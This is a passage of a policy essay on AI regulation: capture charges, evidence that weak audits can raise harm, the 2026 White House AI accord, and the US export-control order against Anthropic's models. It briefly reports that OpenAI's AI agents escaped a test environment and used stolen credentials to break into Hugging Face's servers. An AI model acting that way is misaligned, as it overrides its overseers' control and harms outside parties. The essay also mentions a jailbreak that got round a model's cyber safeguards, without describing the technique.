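David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused the companies of trying to form a cartel and said that METR had close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The commentator Erick Erickson expanded on the charge in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). He argued that an audit costs about the same whatever the size of the company, so a large developer can afford it and a start-up can't. Legal liability, he said, grows with the harm a product does and would cost Anthropic more, but Amodei's essay did not mention it. Erickson added that investors in Anthropic fund many of the groups campaigning for AI regulation, and that experts from those groups would advise the regulator.

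His point about fixed costs is sound. An audit that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 20% at one that earns $50 million. But legislators can exempt small companies. California's SB 1047, a safety bill from 2024, applied only to the largest AI companies and a narrow class of advanced models. Under such a law, a start-up would pay nothing until it was building models of that class, and by then an audit would cost little compared with training.

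Amodei justified involving the government by saying that competitors who discuss how fast to develop their products may break antitrust law. Erickson treats this as the strongest evidence against him. But someone who sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would have to say the same thing, because the legal problem arises whatever the motive. The remark therefore does little to show whether the plan is a safety measure or a cartel. The alleged ties between METR and Anthropic's backers are better to investigate, because anyone can check an evaluator's funding and staff.

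Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objected to the word "capture", arguing that large companies have no need to capture AI regulation because they are its "father". The objection is useful because the usual story of capture begins with a regulator that once served the public. If an industry drafts the law that creates its regulator, the regulator could serve the industry from the start. But companies can propose a law without writing it, and Congress could adopt Amodei's audits and add the liability that Erickson wants.

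### "AI safety" as a way to avoid rules

Other critics distrust the same companies for the opposite reason. They fear that the companies will offer mild measures of their own to avoid strict ones. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks that AI needs regulation and that President Trump is foolish to deny it, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

SB 1047 is the critics' favourite example. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* points out that large parts of the industry fought the bill hard, even though it was narrow. At about the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to cooperate on testing with the US AI Safety Institute, which had no power to give them orders. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

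Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety techniques to reduce oversight. Some techniques may help them avoid existing laws. In 2018, for example, Google and Mastercard agreed to combine encrypted data so they could tell whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. Google said the encryption prevented either company from seeing the other's personally identifiable information. Privacy laws often apply only to identifiable data, so encryption could both protect customers and help a company argue that it was free to track their spending.

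Other techniques may influence future laws. Yew and Judge describe a circular argument about evaluations, the tests developers use to check whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards when a model reaches a certain level. When legislators propose binding rules, the companies reply that the science of evaluation is too young. Everyone then agrees to fund more research, which makes the voluntary system look more respectable. During the debate over SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

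The companies could be right about this. A law that required unreliable tests might do more to reassure the public than to protect it, and a test can be good enough to justify extra caution without being good enough to justify a fine. Yew and Judge claim only that the techniques can serve two purposes at once, not that they fail. But a company that uses this argument should be able to say how reliable a test would have to be before a law could require it, because without such a threshold the argument would justify waiting forever.

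Google's response to the first draft of the AI Act offers a rare chance to compare a company's requests with the final law. In 2021 Google asked for open-source software to be left out of the Act. It also wanted priority for privacy-enhancing technologies, and warned that these would make it difficult to show regulators the data behind some systems. The final Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under certain other provisions, but contains no explicit exemption for privacy-enhancing technologies. So Google got much of what it wanted on open source but not on privacy-enhancing technologies, and many open-source developers with no connection to Google had also wanted the open-source exemption.

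### Which accusation fits the evidence better

Both accusations could be true. A company might support a rule that requires what it already does and oppose one that would cost it money. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would spare them further spending and force their competitors to catch up. Mandatory audits could have this effect if the leading developers were going to hire auditors anyway.

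The evidence up to 2025 mostly supports the charge that the industry wants weaker rules. The experts feared weak regulation far more than barriers to competition, the arguments that Birhane's team found most often were complaints about regulation, and much of the industry opposed SB 1047. There is less evidence that companies want strict rules to exclude their rivals. That charge rests mainly on who would gain from the proposals of September 2026, which is weak evidence because almost any rule benefits somebody. The details of a bill would be more revealing. If Anthropic or OpenAI lobbied to extend expensive audits to small developers whose models posed little danger, concern for safety would be an unlikely explanation.

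Both sides also assume that AI companies are the ones likely to capture policy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry, among others. These groups might try to use an AI regulator to protect that income. For example, a doctors' association could lobby a licensing board to reject a safe medical model that would take away its members' work. That would also harm the public, but a researcher who looked only at what AI companies wanted would probably miss it.

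## How does weak oversight create danger even when nobody has captured it?

A licensing board can make the public less safe even if no company, profession or minister has ever influenced it. If it approves AI models that it cannot test properly, hospitals that trust its approval may use the models widely and skip their own tests. This false assurance can do more harm than the board prevents.

### When a weak check is worse than none

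Suppose again that developers submit ten models a year and that 5% are unsafe, an average of 0.5 a year. Without a board, 200 hospitals would each test every model on their own patients' records. When a model is unsafe, the tests would reveal the danger at half of the hospitals. The other 100 would use the model, and it would do $1 million of harm at each. The average harm would be $50 million a year (0.5 × 100 × $1 million).

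Now suppose the country creates a licensing board, and 300 hospitals trust its approval enough to use each model without testing it. The table shows what happens if the board is careless and catches 20% of unsafe models, if it is careful and catches 80%, and if it is careless but hospitals trust it less.

| Situation | Unsafe models released per year | Hospitals using each one | Average harm per year |
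|---|---|---|---|
| No board, 200 hospitals test | 0.5 | 100 | $50 million |
| Careless board, 300 hospitals stop testing | 0.4 | 300 | $120 million |
| Careless board, 300 hospitals keep testing | 0.4 | 150 | $60 million |
| Careless board, hospitals ignore its approvals | 0.4 | 100 | $40 million |
| Careful board, 300 hospitals stop testing | 0.1 | 300 | $30 million |

The careless board more than doubles the harm, even though it is right every time it refuses a model. In general, a check increases harm when

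k > 1 / (1 − d)

Here d is the share of unsafe models that the board catches, and k is the harm an unsafe model does after approval divided by the harm it would have done without a board. When hospitals stop testing, k is 3, because 300 hospitals use each unsafe model instead of 100. The board must then catch two-thirds of unsafe models to leave the public no worse off. If hospitals kept testing, k would be 1.5 and the board would need to catch only a third. If they ignored the board, k would be 1, and catching any unsafe models would help.

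The condition does not depend on what share of submitted models are unsafe. If that share were 1% instead of 5%, every figure for harm would be a fifth as large, but the careless board would still cause more harm than having no board.

Assuming that no test ever rejects a safe model, the careless board's approval reduces the chance that a model is unsafe from 5% to about 4%, while the hospital's own test would have reduced it to about 2.6%. A hospital that knew the board's record would not rely on it. But the hospital trusts the board, probably without knowing how many unsafe models it misses, and would learn little from a year without a disaster.

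These figures leave out the benefits of wider use. The careless board's approvals bring 9.5 safe models a year to 100 more hospitals. If each safe model were worth more than about $74,000 to each of those hospitals, the benefits would outweigh the extra $70 million of harm. Weak checks are therefore most dangerous when a failure would be catastrophic and the ordinary benefits are modest.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

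The best experimental evidence on weak checks comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator.

At the prices plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But the average plant paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200.

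Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 plants for their 2013 paper, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half of the plants, the control group, continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other plants and paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of these auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of these auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

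Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked some control plants without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. The auditors had reported that 7% of control plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges put the figure at 59%. Most of the auditors' readings for this pollutant were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low that they would look suspicious.

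Duflo and colleagues rejected the explanation that the industry had captured the regulator and persuaded it to set limits most plants could just meet. In that case the colleges' readings would also have clustered below the limit, and they did not. The auditors were making up results, which they could do even if the regulator was not on the industry's side.

Auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance at plants in the reformed system. Firms that audited under both the old and new rules at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come merely from more honest firms joining the scheme.

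The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. The regulator did use such penalties, and in the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Honest audits might have changed little if the regulator had been unable to punish anyone.

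The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show exactly how much each one mattered. It also tested only part of how false assurance works, because the regulator had not been relying on the audits to keep pollution down. The regulator already considered them useless and gave most only a cursory review.

### Credit ratings before 2008

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, investors relied on credit ratings, which are agencies' judgments of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The banks that packaged home loans into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could switch to another agency if they disliked a rating.

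The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's had given its highest rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, but also flawed models and a lack of resources. Until late 2006, Moody's had no model specifically for securities backed by subprime loans (loans to riskier borrowers). By then it had rated nearly 19,000 of these securities. An honest analyst using the older methods could still have approved many bad securities.

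Other evidence suggests that payment mattered too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared how two agencies rated the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

Regulation made the ratings more dangerous. The commission found that some investors had to use them, and that rules on how much capital banks must hold depended on them. Even a sceptical bank therefore had a reason to buy triple-A securities, so a mistaken rating led far more institutions to hold the same bad debt.

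In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy call this arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators. Evaluators may depend on their clients even more than the rating agencies did, because there are only a few frontier developers and losing one could cost an evaluator much of its income.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its safety work to manufacturers' employees. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf checked much of the design of the 737 MAX airliner, which Boeing wanted to deliver quickly. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

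In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee also obtained a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did work on the FAA's behalf perceived undue pressure.

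In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that information about MCAS had reached different groups at the FAA in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to understand what the whole system could do. An honest official could have read every document she received and still missed the danger. But capture may also have affected the FAA's wider relationship with Boeing, since the House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts on other safety questions at the company's urging.

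The FAA's decisions also led airlines to take fewer precautions. It agreed that pilots who already flew older 737s did not need simulator training for the new aircraft, and it allowed Boeing to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. Before the first crash, most crews flew the 737 MAX without knowing MCAS existed. Knowing about it and practising how to respond would have given them a better chance of correcting a fault that certification had missed.

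### What outside AI evaluators can see

AI developers have more control over outside evaluators than Gujarat's plants had over their auditors. The plants had to submit audits, whereas a developer usually decides whether an evaluator may test a model. Since developers grant access one release at a time, they can respond to an unwelcome finding by not inviting the evaluator back.

Partial access reduces the share of unsafe models that an evaluator catches. Suppose an evaluator's full set of tests would catch 80% of them, but the developer allows only enough access to catch 40%. If approval triples the harm from an unsafe model, the evaluator must catch more than two-thirds of unsafe models to make the public safer. It would do so with full access, but with partial access it makes the public less safe than having no evaluator at all.

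Non-disclosure agreements make this worse. If the evaluator could announce that it had run only half of its tests, hospitals could keep running their own. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full report might explain how to misuse a model or reveal trade secrets. But an evaluator could usually say which tests it was unable to run without doing either.

Even a thorough test soon goes out of date. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that certifying a system at one moment does not work if the system changes between tests. They add that standard tests become too easy as models improve, and that evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are. A developer could also use a powerful model internally for months before an outside evaluator tests it.

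The federal government's own reviews of frontier models have a similar problem. On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked President Trump in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to publish the voluntary framework behind these reviews. If the framework is secret, a hospital that knows the government has reviewed a model cannot tell what the reviewers looked for.

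### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk of SpaceX and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

The accord is only two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should set up:

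1. **Internal controls** to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should ensure that their models do not break into other systems.
2. **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls.
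4. **An independent committee of the board** to oversee this work and receive the auditors' reports.

On paper, the accord covers many of the weaknesses that earlier disasters exposed. The board committee, for example, should learn of problems that managers might prefer to hide. But the accord creates no legal requirements. It carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

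*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord also does not define who may conduct an audit or what independence means. An auditor could help a company design its controls and then assess them. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality, and customers might mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai is right that these definitions are missing, though she runs a firm that sells AI audits and might gain from stricter qualifications for auditors.

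In December the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. As Stan reported, the promises are still voluntary and auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who starts on time might have to wait a month for the standards to judge the company by, and the company itself may have written them.

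Gujarat's failed audit system was stricter in several ways. The state certified auditors, limited how long they could work for the same plant and could punish them for false reports. AI auditors may still be more honest, because they will work for famous, closely watched companies and have reputations to protect. But public scrutiny is a weaker safeguard when the auditor's findings can stay private.

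The accord's effect on public safety depends partly on what it replaces. Even poor audits could help if companies would otherwise have had no outside audits and nobody becomes less careful because of the accord. But the accord could do more harm than good if legislators delay binding rules because of it, or if customers stop running their own tests.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, the non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

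By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing sensitive information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

A week later, Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not describe the violations in any detail.

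Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further explanation. Balesni, who worked with other companies on OpenAI's commitment to keep its models monitorable, believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

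The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have sent METR something that OpenAI's rules did not allow, since a company can legitimately keep secrets even from an evaluator it has invited. OpenAI may also have enforced its rules more strictly because the information was embarrassing. Outsiders could judge better if they could see the rules, a general description of what the researchers shared, and evidence of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety.

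The dismissals could weaken outside checks even if OpenAI was right. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about them had discouraged open disagreement over safety. An employee who does not know exactly what led to the dismissals may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible. Suppose ten employees each know about a different flaw in a model, and each has an 80% chance of mentioning it to METR. METR would hear about eight flaws on average. If the dismissals reduced that chance to 50%, the average would fall to five, but METR's report might look just as thorough.

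### Do weak checks grow into strong ones?

Supporters of voluntary checks can reply that every inspection system needs time to develop. Evaluators gain experience, companies get used to outside inspection, and legislators can later require what has worked. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a standards body whose reviews would start out voluntary and become compulsory once they had been shown to work.

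Steam boilers are a good example of oversight working. In the nineteenth century, boiler explosions were common in the United States and regulation was patchy. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured and learned a lot about why they failed. Massachusetts passed a boiler safety law in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then completed a technical code in 1914, which many states adopted as law.

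But the insurer had a strong reason to be strict, because it had to pay when a boiler it had approved exploded. An AI auditor working for a fixed fee has no such stake unless a court or a contract makes it liable for mistakes. Boiler inspectors also got clear feedback, since an explosion was hard to miss. An AI auditor may never learn that a model it approved had a dangerous flaw, particularly if no one has exploited the flaw yet.

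AI safety frameworks are a more recent example. Developers began publishing them voluntarily in 2023, and some American states have since passed laws on them. The voluntary practice helped lead to these binding rules, but it is less clear that legislators learned from it which frameworks reduce danger. They may simply have written into law what the largest companies were already doing.

Financial auditing is a less encouraging case. Auditors had generations of experience and detailed professional standards, yet accounting scandals still led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight board, but companies still pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues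 wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, despite repeated calls for one.

Experience can therefore improve a checker's methods without making the checker more independent. A voluntary check, such as the METR investigation, can also produce public knowledge, since other evaluators can learn from its report on the Hugging Face incident. The auditors that companies hire under the accord may develop equally useful methods, but if their reports stay private, a future regulator will struggle to learn which methods worked.

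## Can officials abuse powers granted in the name of AI safety or security?

Voluntary audits are weak partly because developers can refuse them. An official with the power to order a model off the market does not need the developer's consent, but could also use that power to punish a company for its politics. In 2026 the US government twice used national security law against Anthropic, and critics called both actions retaliation.

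Congress wrote all of the laws involved for purposes other than governing access to AI models. Ramzanali and Lenhart call this habit of governing new technology with laws meant for other things "regulatory debt."

### Six questions about an order

Officials seldom admit to using a power for the wrong purpose, so outsiders have to infer the purpose from how they acted. Six questions help to tell abuse from an honest mistake or a legitimate decision:

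1. Does a law give the official this power over this kind of conduct?
2. Did the official give reasons that match the purpose of the law?
3. Is there evidence for those reasons that someone independent could check?
4. Did the company get notice and a chance to reply or fix the problem?
5. Did the official treat similar companies the same way?
6. Can the company appeal to someone with the power to overturn the order?

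When an official wrongly issues an order against an AI company, an honest mistake usually comes from faulty evidence, such as an incorrect test result, and the official withdraws the order on learning of the error. Abuse is more likely to show in the official's stated reasons and in unequal treatment, because a pretext for punishing one company often applies equally to others that the official leaves alone. Failure to give notice is weaker evidence of abuse, since an honest official in a hurry may also give none.

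Suppose the imaginary licensing board withdraws a model that failed a safety test but leaves on the market two rival models that failed the same test. Suppose officials with a grudge act this way 80% of the time and honest officials 20% of the time, perhaps because they haven't dealt with the rivals yet. Someone who first thought there was a 10% chance of a grudge should now think it is about 31% (0.08 / 0.26), which is a good reason to investigate but well short of proof.

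In June 2026, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick similar questions. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), was about an order Lutnick had sent to Anthropic six days earlier.

### The order of 12 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of advanced models. Developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release, mainly for its ability to help with cyberattacks. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the order expressly created no licensing requirement, and by late June the government had not published the review's procedures or standards.

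Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June, after giving the government a preview. Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Officials had told Anthropic they would use the release to test the new order, according to sources quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

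Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models.

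The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened the next day. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat.

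Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

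### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government argued that Anthropic had released a dangerous tool and would not withdraw it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. Digital Today reported that the administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings before deciding the evidence was sufficient. FOX Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full cyber abilities.

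Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of Mythos users. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* included a further claim that a group linked to China may have gained access to Mythos 5.

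Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as a narrow technique that had revealed a few simple, already known software flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that nobody had found a way to unlock a wide range of Fable's cyber abilities. A source close to the company also denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

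Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. If this is right, restricting Fable would have done little to stop attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot to gain from the result. Anthropic is also the only source for its claim that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after it improved them.

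An official could reasonably have worried about even a minor jailbreak, because Amazon's researchers found this one within days of the release and someone else might soon have found a worse one. Anthropic itself says it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, but then the same worry applies to every company's models.

### Was it an abuse of power?

The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China. His order covered foreigners from every country and did not identify the military-intelligence use it was meant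 to prevent.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user receives answers but not the model, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. It could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, a possibility Rozenshtein (2026) raised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He thought the legal framework was plausible on its face, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if existing controls already covered it.

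The order was poorly explained and is hard to appeal. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order or its reasons. Bloomberg published a copy of the letter on 16 June. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from the usual court review of agency action, but a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers. Anthropic chose to negotiate, while Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June.

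It is harder to judge whether the government treated Anthropic equally. Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. But Anthropic had said for months that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely, so officials had some reason to treat the company differently. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

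The administration also had a motive to retaliate, because it was already fighting Anthropic over military contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. But a White House official said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the order and that "our hands were tied".

The public evidence that officials followed a poor process, and perhaps exceeded the law, is stronger than the evidence that they were retaliating. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter, which by the company's figures blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That is consistent with a genuine concern about safety. But Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for research, which is also consistent with officials wanting leverage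 over the company.

An honest official who found the same evidence convincing might also have used export controls, because the voluntary review gave the government no power to delay or withdraw a model, though a different commerce secretary might have given Anthropic the weekend to respond. Export controls were also badly suited to the job. The R Street Institute pointed out that the directive did not stop an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner, yet in practice the order cut off Americans too. Much of the harm therefore came from how broad the power was, and would probably have occurred under other officials.

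### OpenAI and presidential regulation

Later in June, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. OpenAI did so on 26 June, the day the government partly restored access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

This makes it less likely that the administration was only trying to punish Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by civil and criminal penalties. A developer that has just seen the government force a rival's best models offline may not feel free to refuse a request.

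The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of intervention "presidential regulation". The president or a cabinet member uses a broad existing power to pressure a company, and the two sides then make a deal. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Meyer and Sitaraman argue that presidential regulation is less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. An agency making an ordinary rule usually has to publish a draft, consider comments and explain its final decision, and a court can check that explanation against the evidence.

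The June order had all three weaknesses. The public learned its terms from Anthropic and from a leaked letter. No legislature had voted on when the government should withdraw a model, and the order did not say what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. Fable was legal to offer to foreigners on 9 June, illegal without a licence on 12 June and legal again on 30 June, although Congress had not changed the law.

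### The case for acting fast and in secret

Ordinary rule-making can take months or years, which is too slow if attackers could exploit a model tomorrow. Publishing the evidence might also teach them how to exploit it. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless describes a sweeping suspension as the cautious choice in such a case, with the government stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later. On this view, the system worked as intended when the government issued the directive.

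This argument can be strong even when a jailbreak is probably harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a jailbreak is serious, that a serious one would do $200 million of damage a day, and that shutting the model down would cost its users $10 million a day. Leaving the model online would cause $20 million of expected damage a day, twice the cost of a shutdown, so the government should shut it down at once.

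But suppose independent experts could find out within three days whether the jailbreak was serious. A three-day shutdown would cost $30 million and prevent $60 million of expected damage. If the experts then found the jailbreak harmless, keeping the model offline for another 15 days would cost $150 million and prevent no damage. Urgency can therefore justify acting without much notice, but it is a much weaker reason for avoiding a prompt review afterwards. Officials could also keep the evidence secret from the public while letting the company and a judge examine it in private.

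### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The terms for military use had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

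Hegseth objected that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. The democratic argument for his position is serious, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a technology company. Under Secretary Emil Michael added in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. According to his later account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

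According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

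Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on two laws that let the department exclude risky suppliers, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

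### Two courts disagree

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Congress had passed the law at issue in 2010 to address the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage military systems. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of such a risk, and that nothing in the law let Hegseth order contractors to boycott a company. The law also required him to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the government's records did not show that he had considered any.

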